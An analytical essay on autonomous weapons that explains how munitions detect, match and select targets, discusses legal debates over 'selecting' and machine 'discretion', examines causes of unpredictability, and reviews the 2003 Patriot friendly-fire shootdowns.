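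In the last part of processing, the weapon compares the object with the target profile. Engineers can write the rule for this comparison by hand. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of a landmine that detonates if the weight on it lies between two values. A radar-hunting munition could use a longer rule, requiring the frequency, pulse length and spacing between pulses each to fall within a stored range. An engineer can read such a rule and see why an object passed or failed.

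It is much harder to write down what a launcher looks like from every angle, in every light and under a camouflage net, so engineers often train a neural network, a program that passes the pixel values through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a score. During training, they show it thousands of images that people have labelled "launcher" or "not launcher". After each batch, the training program compares the scores with the labels and slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers used in the multiplications, to reduce the error. As Boulanin and Verbruggen point out, the programmers do not have to define the solution themselves. They still need to supply suitable examples, and a person cannot read the finished weights as a rule.

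The two methods can also differ in what they match. A Harpy recognises an enemy radar by its transmissions, which are what make it a radar in use. An image classifier has to rely on visible features that usually go with a launcher, such as long tubes on a truck bed. Sari calls these proxy features, and argues that the classifier's reliability depends on how closely they follow the facts that matter in law. The gap between visible features and those facts is wider for people. A camera may detect a firearm, but Article 36 argues that this detection, even combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location, would not make the person holding it a lawful target.

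The experts in Geneva argued for years over the verb "identify", and Sari finds at least five meanings of it in their discussions: detecting an object, confirming that it is the one target already selected, matching it to a profile, drawing up the profile, and judging that the object is a lawful target. The first three belong to processing. People do the fourth before launch. With a weapon like the Harpy, they also do much of the fifth in advance, when they decide that enemy air-defence radars as a class are lawful targets.

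### Selecting

Processing leaves the weapon with a list of objects, each with a position and a score. Selecting turns the list into one output. The munition over the valley may be able to attack the first object, attack the second, keep searching, or end the search and destroy itself in an empty field.

Constraints remove options from this set. The instructions may forbid strikes outside a box on the map, after a certain time, within 300 metres of a hospital, or on anything that scores below a threshold. A ranking rule then puts the remaining options in order. It might put the highest-scoring object first, or the nearest, or air-defence vehicles ahead of artillery. A constraint rules out a strike beside the hospital, whereas a ranking rule that merely puts more distant objects first will still send the munition there if there is no other target.

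Holding fire has to be one of the program's options. A program that only ranks targets will always rank one first, even when every object on the road is a poor match. The designer also has to decide what a munition already in flight should do if it holds fire, because it will come down somewhere when its fuel runs out.

Selection rules range from simple to elaborate. Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguish reactive control, which follows fixed if-then rules, from deliberative control, which compares the likely consequences of several actions and scores them against a goal. Their example of deliberative control is the European air-to-air missile Meteor, whose software calculates the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a target that is already set. Deliberative control can deal with situations its designers did not foresee, though Boulanin and Verbruggen stress that it still does only what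 its program prescribes.

Sari would not say that a mine selects its target. In his view, selecting means preferring one alternative to others by some criterion, while a mine typically applies no discriminating criteria and merely reacts. This is convincing for a mine that any footstep sets off, but less so for Boulanin and Verbruggen's mine, whose weight limits are a crude criterion. That mine can either detonate or not, and its fuse determines which. The three-step model can describe this mine without settling whether the law should treat it as selecting a target.

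### The three steps as one rule

The whole sequence fits into a short formula:

aₜ = f(hₜ, m)

Here t is the present moment, and hₜ is the history of sensor readings from the first, x₁, to the latest, xₜ. The stored instructions, m, include the software, target profiles, thresholds, map boundaries and orders for this flight. The rule f turns hₜ and m into aₜ, the one permitted action the weapon takes at that moment.

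Collecting supplies hₜ. The rule f consists of the other two steps:

eₜ = P(hₜ, m)

aₜ = the option a in Aₜ for which r(a, eₜ, m) is highest

P is the processing, and eₜ is the estimate it produces, such as a list of vehicles with their positions and scores. Aₜ is the set of options the instructions permit given that estimate, including holding fire. The function r gives each option a number used to rank it. The instructions also need a way to break ties, such as choosing the nearer object.

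The formula uses the whole history of readings because tracking and repeated detection depend on earlier ones. Two munitions with identical software can therefore respond differently to the same scene if one has followed a truck for a minute and the other has just arrived. A simple pressure mine needs only the latest reading. If an operator supervises the weapon, a command to stop counts as another reading.

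The same history and the same instructions always produce the same output, unless the program draws random numbers or changes its own instructions by learning. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that designers rarely use random draws in weapons and other systems whose failure could kill people. Before launch, a commander can know much of what is in m but still cannot work out the output, because the readings in hₜ do not yet exist.

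### Three vehicles on a road

Suppose the munition over the valley detects three vehicles, A, B and C, and its classifier scores them at 0.91, 0.88 and 0.47. The munition is programmed to attack the object with the highest score, but to hold fire if nothing reaches a threshold of 0.80. C falls below the threshold and A scores higher than B, so the munition attacks A.

If B's score rises by 0.04, to 0.92, and everything else stays the same, the munition attacks B instead. A was only 0.03 ahead, so any larger rise in B's score would change the target. The table shows this change and several others, each starting from the original scores and instructions.

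| Change | Permitted targets | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | Attack A |
| B's score rises by 0.04 | A, B | Attack B |
| A's and B's scores both fall by 0.12 | None | Hold fire |
| Users raise the threshold to 0.90 | A | Attack A |
| Users raise the threshold to 0.95 | None | Hold fire |
| Users put A's location off limits | B | Attack B |
| The rule takes the first match, and B comes into view first | B | Attack B |

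A small change in a reading or in the instructions can change which vehicle the munition destroys. The score measures only how closely B resembles the profile, so the rise of 0.04 does not make B a more important or more lawful target. A score of 0.92 does not necessarily mean a 92 per cent chance that B is a launcher. Under this rule, the munition attacks the vehicle that most closely resembles the profile, which may not be the one the commander most wants to destroy.

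Designers can make the output less sensitive to small changes, for example by programming the munition to keep the target it has already selected unless another leads by at least 0.05. If it has selected A and B's score then rises to 0.92, it stays with A, because B leads by only 0.01. But if B reaches 0.92 before the munition has selected anything, it attacks B. The rule prevents the munition from switching back and forth, but the target now depends on when B's score rose, so an observer who knows only the final scores can no longer tell which vehicle it will hit.

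### A drone with target lock

Perennial Autonomy's Hornet, an attack drone that Ukrainian forces use, shows how an operator and software can share the three steps. It communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Steep dives and sharp turns can break that connection, and Russian jamming can cut the links between drones and their operators. To cope with this, many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock, which keeps the drone on course for the object its operator marked even if the link fails, according to HuffPost's 2026 article *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo cuando Rusia*. The article is based on an account that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, gave to Business Insider.

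Such guidance may follow a preprogrammed procedure or use more advanced artificial intelligence, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, which reported on the same interview. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), describes drone AI in general as software that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to match. He adds that the software does not understand the situation as an operator does.

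The operator therefore chooses which object the drone should hit and when the final approach begins. The software determines which part of each new image shows that object, how to correct the course, and exactly where and when the drone strikes. In the formula's terms, the operator has reduced the permitted targets to one.

That reduction lasts only as long as the drone tracks the right object. A common kind of tracker stores the marked patch of the image and searches each new frame for the area that resembles it most, close to where it expects the object to be. Suppose the marked truck passes a similar one, and for a few frames the tracker scores the wrong truck at 0.90 and the right one at 0.86. The drone may then follow and hit the wrong truck, which nobody marked, even though its instructions never allowed it to pick another target. The designer also has to decide what the drone does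 if nothing in the image matches well, such as flying on to the last known position, searching again or breaking off.

Zhluktenko says that people remain substantially involved in all the systems now in use, especially in choosing targets. Other accounts describe drones that leave more to the software. One expert in UNN's report describes an operator guiding a drone to the target area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. He also warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled close by in trucks, and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine's account, relayed by Dnes.bg, some drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes, and their warheads went off automatically when they detected their targets.

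*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute with the Ukrainian site AIN, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets themselves. These claims come from a country at war with Russia, and a recovered drone's software would be better evidence. The study also notes that in the 1980s American Tomahawk missiles already navigated by matching camera images to stored pictures. A weapon with a camera and image-matching software is therefore not necessarily autonomous.

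### What people settle before launch

The three-step model starts when someone activates the weapon and represents everything people did earlier with the single letter m, so it leaves out most of the work of choosing targets. Sari describes how NATO does this work in a planned operation. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, first approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Intelligence staff find and describe particular candidates, and others check whether the information is accurate and recent. Each target then goes through a formal legal review. Some approved targets carry restrictions, and a separate no-strike list records what forces must not attack. The force commander approves a final list in order of priority. Just before attacking, the crew must still confirm that the object they are targeting is the one on the list.

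Staff apply the same kinds of test to targets that appear unexpectedly, but more quickly and less formally. In both procedures, people start with many candidates and remove them in stages.

A searching munition performs only the end of this process. Sari considers it unrealistic at present for a deployed weapon to perform all of it, because the weapon would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to the same information and the ability to assess how reliable each source is. With the Harpy, people decide that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile the library of signals, set the required level of certainty and choose the search area before the munition takes over.

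Sari concludes that target selection is not fully automated even in an autonomous weapon. This is true of the process as a whole, but with a searching munition, people choose only the category of target. The software then selects which member of that category to strike, which can determine whether a particular vehicle's crew lives.

Users can also change which decisions they leave to the machine. The Israeli SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that uses machine learning to recognise targets. Its operator normally selects a type of target and assigns a particular one to each bomb. According to its maker, Rafael, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine what the bomb may do if it cannot find that target. In 2019 Rafael described automatic selection of a second target as a possible later addition. Sari describes a hypothetical case in which the bomb searches an area for both air-defence vehicles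 and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and tracks one of them until impact.

The foreword material to *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, treats autonomy as one capability within an arrangement of organisations, policies, guidance and human control. It also says that truly autonomous systems do not exist, which is true only if "autonomous" is defined much more strictly than in the American directive. Its broader point applies to the three vehicles on the road, because people chose the training images, set the threshold at 0.80 rather than 0.95, and sent the munition over that road on a day when other trucks were using it.

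## Judging how much discretion a weapon has

A weapon's discretion is the range of outcomes that human instructions leave the machine to settle during operation. An order to attack one particular truck leaves little open, while an order to attack any truck of that model on a certain road leaves open which truck the munition hits, and usually when and where. Discretion in this sense describes the instructions and software, and does not imply that the machine understands or intends anything.

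### Three questions

An assessor can judge a weapon's discretion in a given attack by asking what people fixed beforehand, what they left open, and what rule settles it.

As with the Harpy, people set the target profile, the matching threshold and the search area, and they also write the order. An assessor who reads only the order will miss the limits in the software, and the technical manual alone won't show how large an area the crew entered.

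The matters left open to a weapon usually include which objects it strikes, how many, where and when, and whether it attacks at all. It helps to judge each separately, because a weapon can have wide discretion over one and none over another. A landmine, for example, stays where someone laid it and explodes once, but who its victim is and when it explodes may remain open for decades.

Asking what rule a weapon follows distinguishes discretion from inaccuracy. Nobody decides exactly where an unguided bomb will land, because that depends on wind and small errors at release. But the bomb has no rule for responding to what lies below, so it has no discretion. A weapon also has no discretion over its target if an operator picks the target from a video feed during the flight.

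### Two orders

Suppose an army can give one of two orders. The coordinates order is "strike the vehicle at these coordinates", and the army sends one munition to carry it out. The radar order is "strike any radar of this type within 100 square kilometres in the next two hours", and the army sends four munitions, each able to destroy one radar.

| Matter | Coordinates order | Radar order |
|---|---|---|
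| Target | People chose it | The software picks from whatever matches |
| Place | One position | Anywhere in a square ten kilometres on a side |
| Time | Launch time plus flight time | Any moment in two hours |
| Number | One | None to four |
| Rule | Fly to the stored position | Attack a radar whose signal matches the profile |

Under the order to strike a set of coordinates, the munition controls little more than its course and the last few metres of its aim. Sari notes that missiles of this kind cannot select targets. Lacking that ability does not make them safe. If the vehicle drives off and a bus parks in its place, the munition hits the bus, because its instructions do not let it respond to the change.

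The radar munitions have more discretion than the missile that flies to fixed coordinates because the people who gave the order specified less. They left the target, place, time and number open. The munitions may use very simple software that attacks the first radar whose signal matches the profile, while the missile might need far more elaborate software just to navigate.

Counting the possible outcomes gives a rough idea of how much discretion a weapon has. If five matching radars are in the area, the four munitions could destroy none of them or any combination of up to four, which makes 31 possible outcomes, ignoring timing. If the officers shrink the area to a corner containing only two of the radars, the number falls to four. If the enemy instead drives three more radars into the original area, it rises to 163, even though the order and the software are unchanged. An assessor therefore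 also needs to know what is in the area, or at least what could enter it.

The count is crude because it treats all combinations alike. A commander may worry more about four combinations when one of the radars is beside a clinic than about 163 combinations in an empty desert.

Some cases, such as missiles that lock on after launch, fall between the two orders. If a crew knows that the area contains only one radar of the right type, the radar order amounts to an order to destroy that radar, as long as the crew's information is correct. A wider search leaves more of the decision to the software.

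### Discretion without understanding

Paul Scharre told UN delegates, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), that an autonomous weapon need not be intelligent or self-aware, learn, or have free will. He compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess on its own without being self-aware and beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

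The three questions also apply to Deep Blue. Its programmers fixed the rules of chess and a method for valuing positions. They left the choice of each move to the program, which searched ahead and took the move with the best value. A Harpy selects which radar to strike by a much simpler rule, and it has no more understanding of air defence than Deep Blue had of chess. Neither would have counted as autonomous under Britain's 2017 test, which required a grasp of higher-level intent.

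Deep Blue always had the exact position of every chess piece, whereas a weapon has to infer its surroundings from imperfect sensor readings. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a machine without understanding will make good decisions.

Some readers may object that a program which always gives the same output for the same input has nothing left to settle. The earlier formula, aₜ = f(hₜ, m), helps to answer this. Let F(h, m) stand for the result of a whole flight, such as "destroys radar B at ten past two", when the sensors take in the readings h and the stored instructions are m. The weapon's discretion is then a set of results:

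D = the results F(h, m) for every h in H

Here H is the set of all histories of readings the munition could encounter in the area and time that people allowed. In a fully deterministic program, each history h leads to exactly one result, but different histories can lead to different results, so D, the set of possible results, may still be large. D contains thousands of results under the radar order but only one under the coordinates order, apart from small differences in the point of impact.

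An engineer who knew when each enemy crew would switch on its radar, and where each munition would be at that moment, could calculate which radars the munitions would strike. Neither the program nor the order contains that information, so the people who wrote them have not decided which radars will be struck. Random draws in the software would make the result harder to calculate but would not necessarily increase D.

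### What it means to select a target

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on the verb "select", which has at least two meanings. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it could mean merely that something triggers the weapon, in which case mines select their targets, or it could mean "selection among" targets. They concentrate on weapons designed to select among targets.

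Sari also takes selecting to mean choosing among candidates, and he finds the same meaning in Additional Protocol I. When attackers can choose between several military targets that offer a similar advantage, the protocol requires them to select the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

Sari holds that a Harpy selects its target even if it attacks the first matching radar without comparing it with others, because it searches among many possible objects and separates those that match its library from those that do not. Some weapons also rank the matches, which is a separate task.

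It is also unclear how much of an attack "selecting" covers. In 2015 the ICRC used the verb for the whole sequence of searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Britain took a narrower view in 2018, when it told UN experts that systems such as Phalanx can detect targets by parameters people have set, but cannot both detect and select them by their own reasoning. In its 2019 *Ntaganda* judgment, the International Criminal Court treated selecting as a decision close to the decision to attack and separate from identifying an object.

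If selecting a target means only giving the final approval, as in the narrow meaning, a state could have an operator press "approve" for every target the machine proposes, without examining any of them, and then deny that its weapon is autonomous. Sari therefore prefers the wide meaning. He would base the definition on which selection tasks people perform before activation and which they delegate to the machine. Answering the three questions provides much the same information.

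Discretion is broader than selecting in either of Sari's senses. An order to lay a pressure mine leaves open who the victim will be, whether or not anyone says that the mine "selects" that person. An officer can therefore work out what an order leaves open without settling what "select" means, although a treaty drafter has to settle it.

### Whether the word misleads

"Discretion" usually describes people. A judge, for example, has discretion over a sentence and has to answer for how she uses it. Applying the word to a munition may lead people to imagine that the machine weighs its options and should take some of the blame. The legal scholar Tim McFarland rejects this usage in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), writing that no computer can "exercise discretion about whether or not to execute a particular instruction".

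Restating a claim without a disputed word can show whether the disagreement is only about that word. "The Harpy has discretion over which radar it strikes" becomes "the crew did not specify which radar to strike, and the software picks one by comparing signals with its library". McFarland could accept the second sentence, and anyone who uses "discretion" as defined here can agree that a Harpy cannot disobey its program, so to that extent the dispute is only about the word.

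Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, warns that a sophisticated weapon creates a "chimera of discretion". A sensible commander knows that a mine is dumb and restricts its use accordingly. With a more sophisticated weapon, Lieblich argues, the commander will be inclined to treat the machine's apparent discretion as the judgement that the law requires of people. He cites work on people's tendency to rely heavily on computers, but his claim about commanders remains a prediction.

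The risk is a good reason to word orders and accident reports carefully. "The officers left the choice of radar to the software" gives the same information as "the weapon had discretion over the radar", and also makes clear who left the matter open. Two of the three questions are also about what people did. The definition does not imply that a commander may treat the weapon as a subordinate.

### Autonomy as a form of human control

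McFarland argues more broadly that autonomy is a form of human control, which people exercise in advance through software. He had already described it as a form of control in *Understanding Weapon Autonomy* (2020). In his chapter for Liivoja and Väljataga, he imagines a cyber weapon that scans a network for a particular type of database. The program damages any system that matches its stored description and otherwise keeps searching. In McFarland's view, the developers chose the targets when they wrote the description and the conditions for attack, although an observer might think the program is choosing them.

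ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a blog post that does not represent the organisation's official position, similarly argues that an attacker who uses an autonomous weapon replaces a live human decision with a process that people defined earlier. According to the post, such a weapon "selects targets" in a strictly technical sense, but the phrase could be misleading in a debate about control.

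The Stuxnet worm, which disabled centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, was sophisticated and operated alone, yet had little discretion over what to damage. Its developers expected it to have no internet connection, so they put everything it needed into the code. The worm had to find its own way through the plant's computers, but its developers had defined its target very narrowly. The security company Symantec reconstructed how they might have worked. They would first have needed the plant's design documents, because every industrial controller has its own configuration, and then a replica of the equipment to test the code on. Symantec estimated that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months.

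McFarland's imagined database weapon may leave more undecided. If two databases on the network match the description, the developers have chosen the type, but the network's layout may determine which one the program reaches first. People still wrote every instruction, but that is equally true of an order to destroy one truck with a known number plate and an order to destroy any vehicle in a province, so it cannot show how much control people have over the result. The ICRC post partly recognises this when it says that some operators of autonomous weapons may decide on individual targets much as they would with manual weapons, while others make only "broader, more policy-like decisions".

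Another of McFarland's examples is a radar that keeps its rate of false alarms constant. Suppose its engineers want noise to cause a false detection only once in 10,000 readings. If the strength of the noise follows an exponential distribution, a common pattern, the radar can do this by setting its detection threshold at about 9.2 times the average noise. When jamming triples the noise, the radar triples the threshold. It may then fail to report a faint echo that it would have reported before the jamming. The radar sets the threshold using a multiplier the engineers chose, and the operator may not know the threshold's current value.

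McFarland would say that the radar is still carrying out its users' intent. This is right about the false-alarm rate, which the users chose. It is less convincing about the missed echo, because the users accepted that the radar would miss some objects but never decided that it should miss this one.

Software that keeps learning after it enters service is a harder case. McFarland holds that the learning process represents the operator's intent. A reader of the ICRC post objected that programmers control a weapon only until it learns something they could not have anticipated. The reply was that developers must limit what a weapon can learn and verify that anything it learns stays within legal and ethical limits. It left open whether developers must anticipate every change or only guarantee the limits, and whether each significant new behaviour requires another legal review. Developers and legal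 reviewers will have to answer these questions however they define "control".

So the dispute over whether autonomy "is" control is largely about wording, but people still disagree substantively about how much control is enough. McFarland does not think that writing the software always gives people enough control. In his 2022 article *Minimum levels of human intervention*, he argues that the people responsible for an attack need enough information about it, including how the weapon behaves and interacts with its surroundings, and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change. For the radar order, this might require a radio link that lets the crew call off the munitions, or a search much shorter than two hours.

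Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, adopts McFarland's definition of autonomy but notes that it does not necessarily close the "responsibility gap" for war crimes. Software may carry out an unlawful attack even though no person had the state of mind that the crime requires. The programmers' earlier control over the software does not show that any of them intended that attack.

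### Discretion bound in advance

Lieblich and his fellow legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti use "discretion" more strictly, to mean fresh judgement of a particular case by someone who can reflect on their own reasoning. Lieblich, presenting their argument to UN delegates, said that a programmed weapon cannot do this. He argued that people bind their own discretion when they program and launch the weapon, and that acting on discretion bound in this way is arbitrary, even if a particular attack turns out well.

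Lieblich says most modern conflicts are between states and armed groups, often in failing states where no accountable government protects civilians. On this view, an army that decides whether those civilians live or die exercises power over individuals, much as a government does, and should follow basic principles of administrative law. One of these forbids officials to restrict their own discretion in advance.

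Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, in which the House of Lords allowed a ministry to refuse grants for cheap items as a general rule, provided it would still listen to an applicant with something new to say. A munition without a radio link, by contrast, cannot take account of anything its designers did not provide for.

Lieblich argues that this principle shows respect for the person affected, and that it leads to better decisions over time because nobody can foresee every situation. He admits that the law of armed conflict does not refer directly to administrative law. But Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and he reads this as a duty to keep exercising judgement until the last moment before firing.

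Lieblich also answers several replies to his argument. If programmers exercise the discretion, he says, they do so too early. If the commander exercises it, he argues, either the commander cannot predict how the weapon will operate, or the weapon is so predictable that it must be too simple to meet the law's complex standards. Nor does he think it helps to program the weapon to stop when a situation becomes too complex, because recognising complexity itself requires judgement. Even where only soldiers are present, someone has to judge whether a particular soldier is wounded or surrendering.

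The dilemma is the weakest part of this defence. It leaves out statistical prediction, which lies between exact foresight and none. It also depends on the surroundings being complex, whereas a simple weapon might comply with the law in a desert where only enemy radars transmit a certain signal. Lieblich replies that such battlefields are rare because most wars are asymmetric. This reply was more persuasive in 2016 than it has been since 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine set two states with large armies and air defences against each other.

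A further reply is that nobody can recall a bullet either. Lieblich answers that circumstances are very unlikely to change while a bullet is in flight, whereas an autonomous weapon may operate for a long time. He suggests that mines, which also wait a long time, may be indiscriminate for the same reason. But a longer delay does not always mean that a machine has more discretion. A cruise missile flying 800 kilometres to fixed coordinates at 800 kilometres per hour is in the air for an hour, long enough for the bus to park there. A searching munition with a five-minute limit leaves much less time for circumstances to change. Lieblich's reasoning is therefore partly an objection to long delays, and it applies to some weapons that do not select targets.

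Part of the disagreement is about what "discretion" means. Lieblich would say that the munitions under the radar order have none, while by the definition used here they have a great deal. Both descriptions fit the facts. The officers have left the choice of individual radars to the software, so no person makes a fresh judgement about each one.

The remaining dispute is about what the law requires. Sari reaches a conclusion partly similar to Lieblich's without using administrative law. He argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack, so an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still verify that the object on a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. He cites the *Dragomir Milošević* case, in which appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the character of a zone did not make attacks there lawful and required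 a case-by-case assessment.

Sari concludes that nobody can fully fulfil this duty when activating a searching weapon, because the weapon has not yet found its target. He reads the ICRC as suggesting that operators must fulfil it completely before launch. If both are right, few searching weapons would allow operators to meet the duty. Sari would divide verification between people and the machine, so that some of it takes place after launch. Lieblich would not accept this where lives are at stake, because he holds that people must make the final targeting decisions.

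The main question is therefore whether matching an object to a profile can count as part of verifying it. The argument that it can is stronger for a radar, which the munition recognises by its transmissions, than for a truck.

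## Finding what in the system makes exact outputs hard to predict

Commanders often can't predict which target a weapon's software will choose, which is one reason they worry about leaving the choice to it. The difficulty comes partly from the weapon's surroundings and partly from the weapon itself. The main technical causes are the number of conditions the software responds to, the speed at which errors spread between components, classifiers whose rules nobody can read, software that keeps learning, and interactions between machines.

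### Unpredictable but not random

A weapon can be unpredictable even if its program is deterministic. The crew cannot calculate the output before launch, because it depends on sensor readings that do not exist yet.

For example, suppose a number sequence starts at 7, and each new number comes from multiplying the previous one by 5, adding 3, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 16. The first seven numbers are 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5. They look haphazard, but anyone who knows the rule and the starting number can continue them without error. Someone who knows the rule but thinks the sequence started at 8 will predict that the second number is 11, when it is 6.

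Conversely, a munition that picked at random between two equally good targets would still be statistically predictable, because over many flights it would hit each about half the time.

After a surprising strike, engineers can replay the recorded sensor readings through the same software. If the output is the same every time, the program is probably deterministic, and people were surprised because they did not know the readings or had not worked out how the software would respond to them. If the output varies, the engineers should look for random draws, small timing differences between processors or a hardware fault.

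Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a complex system may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but that nobody can confidently verify its behaviour in all of them. This is a more careful claim than Ilachinski (2017) makes in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the American research organisation CNA. He calls AI "fundamentally unpredictable", partly because it surprises even its developers. That goes too far, because surprise depends on what the observer knows. One of his own examples is a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue that stunned Kasparov. Years later, one of the machine's designers suggested that a programming bug had caused it.

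### Too many combinations

Suppose a munition's behaviour depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether satellite navigation works and whether a second radar is transmitting. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one test a minute, day and night, trying them all would take about two years. With 30 conditions it would take more than 2,000 years. Real conditions such as temperature have many values, and the order of events can matter too.

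These figures overstate the difficulty if most conditions do not affect each other. A fault that needs two particular conditions will appear in a quarter of all combinations, so testers will soon find it. With 20 conditions, as few as eight well-chosen tests can cover all four settings of every pair. But a fault that needs ten particular conditions appears in only one combination in 1,024, and a fault that needs all 20 appears in only one of more than a million.

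Such faults typically appear after a system has passed its tests, in circumstances that each seem ordinary. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testers knew about the date line but had not discovered how the software would respond to crossing it. All eight aircraft failed together because they ran the same software. An army that launches 100 identical munitions runs the same risk, so a low average failure rate can conceal a small chance that all of them fail at once.

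A system's output can also depend on how long it has been running. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile. In a 1992 report quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, the US General Accounting Office attributed the failure to a software error that made the tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and binary arithmetic cannot store one tenth exactly, so each count added a rounding error of about a ten-millionth of a second. An hour-long test would have shown almost no error, but after 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels more than half a kilometre.

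More code also means more mistakes. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the best of these rates would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's code to zero, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and needed teams of engineers to check it. Most coding errors never cause an accident, but nobody knows which of the errors left in a program could.

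### Tight coupling

Components are tightly coupled when a failure in one quickly affects the next, leaving people little time to step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, however rarely, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Scharre applies this theory to autonomous weapons.

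His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, which blocked their water. A repair tag hid the light that would have alerted the operators. As the reactor overheated, it shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. That valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

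In a weapon, a false radar detection can pass to the tracker, the classifier and the launcher in less than a second if no step waits for a person. Each component may process the wrong information correctly. An investigator can recognise this pattern in the logs, where the early error reappears in every later stage. The operator's displays may all agree because they depend on the same faulty reading.

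Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to if one event can defeat several of them. Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 occasions will all fail once in a million if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if the same event always causes all three failures. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators.

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is of little use without an accident rate. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident on each mission, the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 missions is about 63 per cent. An army that flies 50 missions may never have one. Engineers often cannot estimate the rate accurately when they do not know which failures could combine, which is the more serious problem and one that Scharre also raises.

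### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's finding that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars.

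The Patriot system classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to its identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. A Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, MIT Technology Review explains. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

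The British board found that many factors contributed. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board also criticised the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery crew's training and the planning of air routes. It concluded that if the battery crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

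US Central Command put more weight on the identification failure. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's investigators found that the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent. The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British board also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, by which it meant that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The crew approved the launch, so the Patriot did not select and attack the Tornado without further human action.

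On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, though accounts of the case conflict. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's account that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But the reports were weaker confirmation than they seemed, because both batteries were tracking the same aircraft with the same type of system.

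Scharre's account, which draws partly on correspondence with an Army researcher, begins with a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. An operator who hadn't realised, or had forgotten, that the battery was in automatic mode brought it to "ready", and it fired. The missile may then have locked on to the F/A-18 because it was nearby. The accounts disagree about whether the original track was the jet and whether people ordered the launch. The Patriot was operating as an autonomous weapon if Scharre is right, but people made the final decision if Central Command is right. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, says the F/A-18 was classified as a ballistic missile, but warns that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

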